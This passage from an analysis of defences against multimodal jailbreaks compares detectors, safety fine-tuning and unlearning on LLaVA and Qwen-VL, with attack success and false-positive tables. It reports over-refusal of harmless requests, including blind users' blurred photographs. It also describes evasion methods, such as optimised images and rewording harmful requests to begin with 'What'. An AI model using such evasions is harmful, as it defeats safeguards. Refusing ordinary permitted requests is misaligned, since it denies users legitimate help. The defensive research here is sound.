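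Whether an attack becomes easier to detect as it becomes more successful seems to depend on what the detector measures. The filter in that experiment looks for the harmful request, which the attacker can't give up. FlowGuard measures how the image and text change the start of the answer, and an image that turns a refusal into compliance has to change that start. This plausibly explains the trade-off in FlowGuard's adaptive test, at least for attacks that work through the image.

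CIDER's signal is easier to separate from the attack's success, because many altered images in Xu and colleagues' pilot experiment still worked as jailbreaks after denoising reduced their similarity to the query.

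## Harmless inputs that are blocked

Consistency detectors work only if harmless inputs nearly always look consistent, and CIDER's results cast doubt on this. Xu and colleagues found that CIDER lowered the protected models' scores on MM-Vet, a general benchmark of questions about pictures, by roughly 30%. They had chosen a threshold that lets 95% of clean images pass, which would suggest a loss nearer 5%.

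Blocking 5% of the questions can't explain a 30% fall in scores, whichever questions CIDER blocked. The four open models averaged 18.5 points out of 100 with CIDER, so a 30% fall means they averaged about 26 without it. Blocking 5% of the questions could lower the average by at most 5 points, even if the models would have answered them all perfectly. To lower it by 8 points, CIDER must have blocked at least 8% of the questions, or about 30% if the blocked questions were typical.

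### Why CIDER blocks ordinary questions

The most likely cause is that Xu and colleagues set the threshold using harmful queries and unrelated photographs, not questions about the picture. They didn't repeat the calibration with harmless questions, but research on text-only detectors shows that a threshold set on one kind of prompt can work badly on another. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to prompts from real chatbot users. For MTK, the detector of Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, the false positive rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. Recalibrating on real prompts brought it back to about 5%, but on Llama-2 the average detection rate fell from 96.5% to 57.0%.

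One result counts against this explanation. When Yeon and colleagues ran CIDER on VQAv2, whose questions also match their pictures, the model lost only 6% of its correct answers. But they used a different denoiser and did not publish their threshold for CIDER, which they may have calibrated on similar questions.

CIDER gives each input seven chances to cross the threshold, which may also contribute to the loss. In the worst case, a false positive rate of 35%, this would account for all of it, though the true effect is surely smaller. Xu and colleagues don't report how many MM-Vet questions cross the threshold at each checkpoint, which would measure the effect.

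The remaining possible cause of false alarms is that denoising removes detail from ordinary pictures. The MM-Vet scores provide some indirect evidence for this. CIDER gives the model the original image, so the choice of denoiser can affect the score only by changing which inputs CIDER blocks. The average score was lower with non-local means, the cruder filter, than with the diffusion model, which suggests that losing more detail causes more false alarms. *CoDefend* (2025), a paper on cleaning images before a model processes them, gives an idea of how much detail a diffusion model can remove. It reports that a diffusion cleaner called DiffPure lowered caption quality, as measured with CLIP, by 13.7% on average.

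The breakdown by skill is evidence against lost detail being the main problem. CIDER mostly hurt recognition, knowledge and language generation, and hardly affected reading text, spatial awareness or maths. Lost detail should have hurt questions about small print most. However, these older models may have scored so poorly on reading and maths that their scores could not fall much further.

Xu and colleagues did not directly test any of the three causes. They blame CIDER's policy of refusing everything it flags, which explains why a false alarm blocks a harmless input but not why there are so many false alarms.

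### Passing on the cleaned image

With CIDER-de, the variant that passes the denoised version of a flagged image to the model, MM-Vet scores stayed close to those of the unprotected models. The loss therefore comes from the refusals, and the denoised images must usually contain enough information for a good answer. Denoising can evidently shift an image's embedding far enough to get the image flagged without removing anything the user needs.

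CIDER-de loses most of the protection, though. Xu and colleagues suggest several thresholds for different types of content to balance safety and usefulness, but leave this to future work.

### Blurred photographs

Yeon and colleagues measured how often a model still answers harmless questions correctly with each detector in place. Many of the photographs in VizWiz, which were taken by blind people, are blurred, badly framed or partly blocked. *MOSSBench* (2024) collects harmless requests that multimodal models tend to refuse. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, is included for comparison.

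| Harmless inputs | No detector | CIDER | MirrorCheck | FlowGuard | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 79.4% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 77.1% | 78.9% |
| VizWiz | 56.2% | 35.2% | 38.1% | 53.8% | 55.1% |
| MOSSBench | 82.1% | 76.8% | 77.5% | 79.5% | 74.8% |

On VizWiz, the model lost 37% of its correct answers with CIDER and 32% with MirrorCheck, compared with about 6% and 5% on VQAv2. Yeon and colleagues attribute this to artifacts that appear when a diffusion model redraws a poor-quality photograph. Their version of CIDER used Stable Diffusion, so the original might do better.

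Most of this harm would fall on blind users, who are also among the people who gain most from a model that can describe a picture. They can't easily tell that blur is the problem, and they wouldn't learn from a stock refusal that a steadier shot might work. A firm that checked only its average false positive rate could miss this if few of its customers are blind.

With FlowGuard, the model lost only 4% of its correct answers on VizWiz, although FlowGuard had learned what normal inputs look like from VQAv2 alone. Yeon and colleagues still warn that detectors of this type may disproportionately flag rare but legitimate inputs, and they advise users to train them on varied data and audit the false alarms.

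### FlowGuard's false positive rate

Yeon and colleagues report a false positive rate of 2.4% for FlowGuard across the same three benchmarks, which is probably a slight underestimate. FlowGuard also reduced accuracy by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and both figures can be right only if the model would have answered every blocked question correctly. On VizWiz, the model answers barely half the questions correctly. If the blocked questions were typical, the false positive rate would be about 3.5%.

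The rate depends on the threshold, which a user can set by choosing what share of the harmless training inputs to treat as outliers.

| Training inputs treated as outliers | Average attack success rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 12.9% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 11.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 5.2% |
| 10% | 7.8% | 9.8% |
| Default (block scores above 0.5) | 8.2% | 2.4% |

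The default setting flags fewer harmless inputs than the 5% setting, yet it stops more attacks. Changing the threshold on a single score can't achieve this on the same data, because a threshold that flags fewer harmless inputs also flags fewer attacks. Going by the other rows, the default should have either a false positive rate of about 9% or an attack success rate of about 11%. Perhaps Yeon and colleagues tested the default on different harmless inputs from those they used for the other settings.

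The first row is more encouraging. Without a defense, about 67% of these attacks succeeded, so FlowGuard would still stop nearly four in five of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, while blocking one harmless input in a thousand. The rate of blocked harmless inputs may not hold for real users, given how poorly the text detectors' thresholds transferred.

### Unusual or alarming requests

SelfGuard's false positive rate of 20.18%, far higher than FlowGuard's, comes from a deliberately difficult test. Jing and colleagues rewrote harmless MM-Vet questions by adding instruction-style prefixes, making them longer or requiring several steps of reasoning. SelfGuard flagged 44 of the 218 questions, and JailDAM flagged 76 (34.86%). Both detected more than 99% of the attacks in the same test. Jing and colleagues don't give separate rates for the three kinds of rewriting, but length may contribute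 to the false positives because CLIP's text encoder cuts off long questions.

Another of their tests gives a better idea of what triggers the false alarms. Each column contains 218 harmless inputs.

| Detector | Loosely related image and text | Alarming words | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfGuard | 3.67% | 18.35% | 6.88% |
| JailDAM | 30.27% | 81.65% | 33.95% |
| HiddenDetect (7B) | 5.05% | 44.50% | 11.47% |

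A loose connection between image and text is the smallest source of false alarms for SelfGuard. Harmless questions that contain alarming words cause five times as many. JailDAM flagged 30% of the loosely related pairs even though it has no mismatch score, so those inputs were probably unusual in other ways as well.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also found that every image-text detector they tested flagged more than 10% of requests that sound alarming but are harmless. JailGuard flagged 44.5%, which is unsurprising because it relies on refusals, so an overcautious model will produce false alarms even when nobody has tampered with the input.

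CIDER, MirrorCheck and FlowGuard did better than Llama Guard 4 on MOSSBench, where Llama Guard 4 reduced the model's correct answers by about 9%. The first three don't look for harmful content as such, so a frightening word or object is less likely to trigger them. Llama Guard 4 did much better than CIDER and MirrorCheck on blurred photographs. A firm that blocks whatever either type of detector flags would therefore get false alarms from both.

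### How many flags are attacks?

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. If π is the share of requests that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flagged requests that are attacks is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and the detector flags 80% of attacks and 5% of harmless requests, which is close to CIDER's intended settings. Out of a million requests, 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so only about one flagged request in 600 is an attack.

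The true share of attacks is unknown and will differ between products, so the table varies it along with the other two rates.

| Attacks per million requests | Detection rate | False positive rate | Attacks flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 5% | 80 | 49,995 | 1 in 626 |
| 100 | 100% | 5% | 100 | 49,995 | 1 in 501 |
| 100 | 80% | 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 1 in 126 |
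| 100 | 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 1 in 13 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 5% | 800 | 49,950 | 1 in 63 |
| 10,000 | 80% | 5% | 8,000 | 49,500 | 1 in 7 |

Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% makes a flag about five times as informative, whereas detecting every attack barely helps. But detectors often catch far fewer attacks at such low false positive rates. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four text detectors that use a model's internal states or gradients, with thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate on real users' prompts. None detected more than 41.6% of attacks on average across twelve attack types, even though the best average AUROC was 0.962.

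Refusing every flagged request makes sense if stopping one attack does more good than about 600 wrong refusals do harm. That could be true if the attacks sought help with a biological weapon, but it probably isn't for most requests in jailbreak benchmarks, many of which ask for things like insults or gambling advice.

### Responses milder than refusal

False alarms matter less if a flag leads to something other than a refusal. SelfGuard, for example, warns the model, which can still answer a moderately suspicious request if it seems safe. In tests with LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B, neither model wrongly refused a harmless input. But those inputs were ordinary MM-Vet questions, not the rewritten ones that SelfGuard flags a fifth of the time. The warning also relies on the model's judgement, which is least reliable in the models that most need a detector.

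A firm could instead send flagged requests to a second, more careful check. Suppose this check clears 95% of the harmless requests it receives and confirms 90% of the attacks. In the first example above, the firm would block 72 attacks and about 2,500 harmless requests, so about one in 36 blocked requests would be an attack. The overall false positive rate would fall from 5% to 0.25%, and the detection rate from 80% to 72%. The second check can also be fairly slow, because it runs on only about 5% of requests. Llama Guard 4 took 2.3 seconds per input in tests by Yeon and colleagues, and a check that slow would add an average of just over 0.1 seconds per request.

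This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. CIDER and MirrorCheck would be a poor pair, since both fail on blurred photographs. Llama Guard 4 would probably clear most of the blurred photographs that CIDER flags, because adding it reduced the model's correct answers on VizWiz by only 2%. But an attacker now needs to fool only one of the two checks. With Universal Master Key and VLSU requests, 28.4% of attacks succeeded against Llama Guard 4 and 8.4% against FlowGuard, so using Llama Guard 4 to review FlowGuard's flags would let through some attacks that FlowGuard had caught.

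False alarms also mean that suspending accounts after several blocks in a row would affect some legitimate users. If the false positive rate is 5% and blocks are independent, an ordinary user has a one in 8,000 chance that any three consecutive requests will all be blocked. For a blind user whose photographs CIDER blocks 37% of the time, the chance is about one in 20. Asking for a clearer photograph would be a more sensible first response, and would inconvenience a legitimate user much less than a suspension.

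## Plug-in checks compared with safety training

A firm that controls its model's weights can also train the model to refuse attacks. Weng and colleagues compared this training with CIDER on the same models. Training stopped slightly more perturbation attacks, also stopped many rendered-text attacks, and did almost no harm to ordinary answers. But later work found that such training partly teaches a model to react to how a request begins. An attacker who can optimise an image against the trained model also undoes much of the benefit.

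### VLGuard

Much of this work uses VLGuard, a dataset that Zong, Bohdal and colleagues introduced in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024). They showed that turning a language model into a multimodal one weakens its refusals even when the user sends no image. Vicuna-7B answered 9.5% of the unsafe questions in XSTest, while LLaVA-1.5-7B, a multimodal model built on it, answered 26.5%. Harmful material in LLaVA's training data is part of the cause, but retraining without the 247 examples that a safety classifier flagged lowered the figure only to 22.5%.

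VLGuard's training set has 2,000 images from five existing collections, which include hateful memes, private photographs and deceptive advertisements. GPT-4 judged whether each image was harmful. For a harmful image, it wrote one instruction and a refusal that explains the problem. For a harmless image, it wrote an ordinary question with an answer, and also a harmful request with a refusal. This makes about 3,000 pairs of instruction and response. Because each harmless image comes with both kinds of request, the model has to use the text as well as the image to learn when to refuse. One of the researchers judged 100 of the images without seeing GPT-4's judgements, and disagreed with it on 19.

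The training is ordinary fine-tuning, which makes the written answers more probable. A developer can either mix VLGuard into the model's original training data (about 0.3% of the total for LLaVA-1.5) or fine-tune a finished model on VLGuard plus 5,000 ordinary examples. Fine-tuning the finished LLaVA-1.5-7B took less than an hour on two A100 GPUs and had the following effects.

| Test of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Before | After |
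|---|---|---|
| FigStep attacks answered | 90.4% | 0% |
| Harmful requests about harmless images answered | 87.5% | 0.9% |
| Instructions about harmful images answered | 72.6% | 0.2% |
| Harmful text requests answered when told to begin with agreement | 78.3% | 13.1% |
| Harmless but dangerous-sounding questions refused | 8.8% | 19.2% |

The second row matters most for the comparison with CIDER, which lets such requests through by design.

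The ordinary examples were essential. When trained on VLGuard alone, the model refused 58.4% of the harmless questions in the last row, such as how to kill a Python process. Adding the ordinary examples reduced this to 19.2%, below the 26% refused by Vicuna without an image encoder. The training also generalized to new topics to some extent. A model trained on 500 images with no privacy examples still refused all the privacy-related images in the test set.

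### Training on text alone

Zong and colleagues found that safety training on text alone was not enough for LLaVA, which matters because images with safety labels are expensive to collect. After they trained the model on written harmful requests and refusals, it refused every plain harmful text request in one benchmark but still answered 87% of FigStep attacks.

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a different training objective. They reason that every input, whatever its form, ends up in the language model, so a language model that has unlearned harmful content shouldn't produce it in response to a picture either. They update only the language model and minimise

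$$L=-0.5\,\ell(q_h,a_h)+\ell(q_h,a_r)+D_{KL}\big(P_0(\cdot\mid q_n)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid q_n)\big)$$

where ℓ(q, a) = −log P(a | q) is low when the model finds answer a likely. The term with the harmful question q_h and harmful answer a_h has a minus sign, so training makes that answer less likely. The term with a_r makes a refusal more likely. The divergence keeps the model's predictions on normal questions q_n close to those of the original model P₀. "Unlearning" is a slightly generous name for this, since the refusal term is just ordinary safety training.

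On LLaVA-1.5, the success rate of Jailbreak in Pieces fell from 75.7% to 7.5%, and that of a sample from JailBreakV-28K fell from 37.5% to 1.8%. The rates on LLaVA-1.6 were lower still, at 2.1% and 1.6%. The result for Jailbreak in Pieces is more impressive because JailBreakV-28K consists mostly of text attacks.

The harmful-answer term is the most likely reason for the conflict, because Zong and colleagues' text data trained models only to refuse. A model can learn to refuse one kind of written question and still be just as able to answer it in another form. This explanation could be tested by training a model on the same text with and without the term and comparing the two versions on FigStep.

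Chakraborty and colleagues also conclude that adding images to unlearning brings no benefit and can take six times as much computation. The evidence that images don't help seems thin. Their multimodal version learned only from FigStep images, which all have the same layout, and the Jailbreak in Pieces attack still succeeded against it 28.5% of the time. Ordinary refusal training on the more varied images of JailBreakV-28K reduced that rate to 7.9%, about the same as text unlearning. Variety in the training data may matter more than whether it includes images.

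### CIDER and VLGuard on the same models

On the four models tested with both defences (LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6, Qwen-VL and the smaller MiniGPT-4), VLGuard leaves a lower success rate than CIDER on every attack. The published averages show CIDER reducing attack success more than VLGuard on three of four perturbation attacks, but they cover different models, because Weng and colleagues tested CIDER on six models and VLGuard on four. The table gives the averages and the separate results for Qwen-VL, all measured with the purpose-built classifier. The numbers in the names of the attacks by Qi and colleagues are the largest change to a pixel, out of 255.

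| Attack | No defense | CIDER | VLGuard | Qwen-VL, no defense | Qwen-VL, CIDER | Qwen-VL, VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi, 16 | 33.1% | 3.9% | 2.6% | 13.0% | 1.3% | 8.5% |
| Qi, 64 | 32.0% | 9.1% | 3.6% | 13.0% | 1.3% | 12.0% |
| Qi, no limit | 32.1% | 3.3% | 2.6% | 9.0% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| ImgJP | 37.4% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 11.0% | 0% | 6.0% |
| FigStep | 31.3% | Not tested | 8.5% | 42.0% | Not tested | 33.0% |
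| MM-SafetyBench | 25.3% | Not tested | 7.5% | 27.0% | Not tested | 25.0% |
| Hades | 27.0% | Not tested | 2.9% | 11.0% | Not tested | 8.5% |

Most of these differences are too small to mean much. The attack success rates against CIDER fit 160 requests per model but not 200, while those against VLGuard fit 200, so the two defenses apparently weren't tested on the same requests. If so, 25 of 640 attacks got past CIDER in the first row and 21 of 800 got past VLGuard. Only the second row shows a clear gap, and it depends on very few images, because each version of the attack uses one universal image per source model. Two of CIDER's developers also worked on this benchmark, so the finding that CIDER doesn't come out ahead is a little more persuasive.

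VLGuard's results also varied sharply between models, which the averages don't show. It stopped every attack in the table on both LLaVA models but barely helped on Qwen-VL, where most of the remaining successful attacks occurred. A firm therefore can't assume that safety training that works on one model will work on another. Zong and colleagues had developed the training on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, training LLaVA for three passes through the data. Weng and colleagues used one pass on every model, with ordinary examples taken from the training sets of LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. Perhaps Qwen-VL needed more passes or examples closer to its own training data.

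The two defenses differ much more clearly in their effect on ordinary performance. On MM-Vet, LLaVA-1.5 scored 30.6 out of 100 without a defense, 19.1 with CIDER and 30.7 after VLGuard training. Across the four models tested with both defenses, the average went from 33.3 to 21.9 with CIDER and to 33.7 with VLGuard. Only MiniGPT-4 got worse with VLGuard training, falling from 22.7 to 20.2.

Training also takes little computation compared with checking every request, even if the firm has to repeat it for each new model. If CIDER takes about one second per input on a comparable processor, checking 7,000 requests uses as much computation as the VLGuard fine-tuning of LLaVA-1.5-7B. At the 8.5 seconds per input that Yeon and colleagues measured, checking about 850 requests uses that much.

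A firm that can't retrain its model can still add a safety instruction to each request. AdaShield-A, which uses another language model to refine such an instruction, did far better than VLGuard on Qwen-VL. It cut the attack success rate from 42% to 0% on FigStep and from 27% to 1.1% on MM-SafetyBench, while Qwen-VL's MM-Vet score hardly changed. But it halved LLaVA-1.5's MM-Vet score to 15.2, so this method's results too depend heavily on the model.

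All of these models date from 2023 or early 2024. Many newer models already refuse most harmful requests written legibly in an image, so both VLGuard and a detector would have less to fix than in LLaVA-1.5.

### Images optimised on the trained model

The comparison makes safety training look more effective than it would be against a determined attacker. Weng and colleagues made most of the altered images on other models and then transferred them, without optimising them against the models trained with VLGuard.

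Zong and colleagues ran that harder test by giving Qi and colleagues' attack access to the weights of each version of LLaVA-1.5-7B. An automatic toxicity classifier graded the answers.

| Version of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Toxic answers, ordinary image | Toxic answers, optimised image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 49.1% |
| VLGuard mixed into the original training | 19.3% | 41.5% |
| VLGuard added afterwards | 15.2% | 37.9% |

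With an optimised image, the trained models gave toxic answers about as often as the original did with an ordinary image. Training made the models safer to begin with but did little to stop the optimisation from working. Zong and colleagues say this is to be expected, and leave such attacks to future work. They mainly wanted to defend against attackers who can only send requests, and training helped more against those. An automated attack that rewrites requests over several rounds succeeded 62% of the time on the original model, compared with 20% and 34% on the two trained ones.

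A detector like CIDER would add most in this situation, since its detection rate doesn't depend on whether the model has learned to refuse. VLGuard training also leaves LLaVA's image encoder unchanged, so the firm wouldn't need to reset CIDER's threshold. To test how much CIDER helps, one could optimise images on a VLGuard-trained model and count how many CIDER flags. However, an attacker with the weights could try to evade CIDER at the same time.

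### Learning the wording instead of the harm

A model that refuses 99% of the harmful requests in a test set may have learned to recognize simple word patterns rather than harm. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) counted the opening words of VLGuard's training questions. More than 80% of the harmless questions begin with "What", and only harmful ones begin with "Share". A model can therefore do well in training by relying on the opening word.

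In one test, researchers reworded harmful requests to begin with "What" without changing their meaning. For example, "Share the steps for…" became "What are the steps for…". On LLaVA-1.5-7B with VLGuard mixed into its training, one such rewording raised the attack success rate from 0.2% to about 25%. With three rewordings per request, at least one worked 55% of the time, and with more the rate approached 90%. Other paraphrases remained ineffective, so the extra attempts alone don't explain the rise.

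The trained model also refused 91.8% of harmless questions when they were reworded to begin with "Share", up from 4.5%. The original model refused 0.4% with either wording. Chen and colleagues then hid individual words from the trained model and found that hiding "What" made it much more likely to refuse harmful requests.

They call the apparent safety of such models a mirage, which is a little too strong. The original model gave harmful answers to 90% of the same requests after three rewordings, so the trained model was still safer under attack. But the near-zero rates on VLGuard's own test set overstate its safety, because the test questions were produced by the same process as the training questions and are presumably worded in similar ways.

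The shortcut may also explain an unfavorable result for VLGuard in the SelfGuard study. Two VLGuard-trained models flagged about 40% of the harmless MM-Vet questions that Jing and colleagues rewrote to be unusual, twice SelfGuard's rate. VLGuard training hadn't lowered scores on the original questions, so the unusual wording seems to trigger the refusals. For example, an added prefix moves "What" away from the start of the question, which may be enough to cause one. On harmless questions from SPA-VL, another safety dataset, VLGuard training raised refusals from 14.7% to 68.7% even without rewording.

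Chen and colleagues propose unlearning as a remedy, using VLGuard's images and questions but not its refusals. Their better method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal representation M(x) of a harmful input x towards a random vector v:

$$\ell_{\text{RMU}}=\|M(x)-c\,v\|^2$$

The constant c sets the length of the target, and separate terms preserve the model's behaviour on harmless inputs. Training never uses a refusal as the correct answer, so it does not teach the model to associate refusals with an opening word. The table compares this approach with VLGuard's usual training.

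| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Original | VLGuard refusals | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 64.3% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Harmful answers, three "What" rewordings | 90.3% | 55.0% | 10.2% |
| Harmless questions refused | 0.4% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Harmless questions refused, one "Share" rewording | 0.4% | 91.8% | 7.6% |
| Correct answers on VQAv2 | 78.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |

RMU's loss of 1.5 points in accuracy is small beside the gains, but the model gave irrelevant answers to 94% of the harmful requests and refused only 5%. This prevents harm, but someone whose innocent question resembles a harmful one would also get an irrelevant answer, with no explanation.

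It is also unclear how well RMU resists an attacker who optimises against it. Chen and colleagues tested a string of optimised characters added to the request, which succeeded only 2.3% of the time. But they had optimised the string on the original LLaVA, using a single request, so the test shows only that this string transferred badly. An easier remedy might be to rewrite VLGuard's questions so that harmless and harmful ones begin with the same words equally often. That would remove this shortcut, though the model could learn others.

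### A trained safety classifier

Llama Guard 4 applies safety training to a separate model, a 12-billion-parameter classifier that checks each input against a fixed list of hazards. A firm can place it in front of any model, including one the firm can reach only through an API. In the tests by Yeon and colleagues, it was larger than the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model it protected.

The table averages their attack success rates on LLaVA-1.5 over the three attacks that work through text and the six that use the image.

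| Attacks | Source of requests | No defense | CIDER | Llama Guard 4 | FlowGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | MM-SafetyBench | 54.6% | 49.0% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| Text | VLSafe | 55.5% | 49.9% | 5.9% | 11.5% |
| Image | MM-SafetyBench | 78.2% | 18.1% | 11.0% | 7.7% |
| Image | VLSafe | 78.5% | 18.9% | 11.4% | 7.7% |
| Image | VLSU | 77.0% | 20.5% | 22.0% | 7.9% |

Of the three, Llama Guard 4 performs best against text attacks and FlowGuard against attacks that use the image. CIDER outperforms Llama Guard 4 only on disguised VLSU requests, and by a small margin.

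Llama Guard 4 struggles with VLSU requests under text attacks as well as image attacks. With Qwen2.5-VL as the protected model, text attacks succeeded between 6.2% and 8.9% of the time with MM-SafetyBench requests, and about 14% of the time with VLSU requests. Llama Guard 4 seems to handle a disguised request, or harm that depends on combining image and text, better than it handles both at once. It is also weak against the colour cipher, which succeeded 20.2% of the time with MM-SafetyBench requests. To find the forbidden words in that attack, it would have to decode the colours.

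### Which defenses complement each other

Two defenses are worth combining only if they miss different attacks. If a firm blocks whatever either one flags, an attack succeeds only when both miss it, so the attack success rate can't exceed the lower of the rates for each defense alone.

Llama Guard 4 and FlowGuard look like a good pair by this standard. With MM-SafetyBench and VLSafe requests, the most successful attack against Llama Guard 4 alone worked 20.2% of the time, and the most successful against FlowGuard alone worked 14.2% of the time. Even if the two detectors' misses overlap as much as possible, each attack should succeed against the pair no more often than against whichever detector stops it better, which is about 9.1% of the time at most. If the misses are independent, the rates would be far lower. For example, the many-shot attack with MM-SafetyBench requests would succeed about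 2% of the time. The rates for the pair are calculated from separate results for each detector, but testing the pair directly would be easy.

Using the two checks together would also combine their false alarms, which would lower the model's accuracy by between 7.3 and 9.9 percentage points on MOSSBench and by at most 2.8 points on VQAv2. Running the checks one after the other would take about 3.6 seconds per input.

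The case for combining VLGuard and CIDER depends almost entirely on attackers who can optimise images on the trained model. The combination is less useful against ordinary attackers. On the two LLaVA models, VLGuard alone stopped every transferred perturbation, so CIDER could add only false alarms. On Qwen-VL, CIDER handled the perturbations without VLGuard, and VLGuard did little about rendered text, which CIDER isn't built to catch.

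CIDER and MirrorCheck also wouldn't help with the shortcut that Chen and colleagues found, because that attack changes the wording and leaves the image unaltered. A classifier such as Llama Guard 4 is a better fit for a safety-trained model, since starting a request with "What" doesn't hide its subject. But Llama Guard 4 and VLGuard-trained models both tend to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a firm would want to measure how often this happens before using them together.

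Safety training can change how well a detector works. In Weng and colleagues' tests, JailGuard, which relies on the protected model's refusals, detected 27% to 46% of attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and 63% to 87% on Qwen-VL, which refuses more readily. Training LLaVA on VLGuard's refusals should therefore make JailGuard more effective, but RMU probably wouldn't, because it makes the model answer off topic instead of refusing. FlowGuard would need refitting after either kind of training, because both change the first-token probabilities it measures. If its signal comes partly from those probabilities being split between refusing and complying, it might also flag fewer plain harmful requests on a well-trained model, though that model would refuse most of them anyway.

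ECSO combines the two approaches more directly by using refusals the model has already learned from text. The model answers the request, then judges whether its own answer is harmful. If so, it describes the image in words and answers again from the description alone. In tests by Yeon and colleagues, this cut the average success rate of the six image attacks with MM-SafetyBench requests from 78.2% to 10.8%, but that of the text attacks only from 54.6% to 52.6%. ECSO would be worth testing on a model with text-only refusal training. That training barely reduced FigStep's success because the request arrived as a picture, which ECSO would turn back into text.
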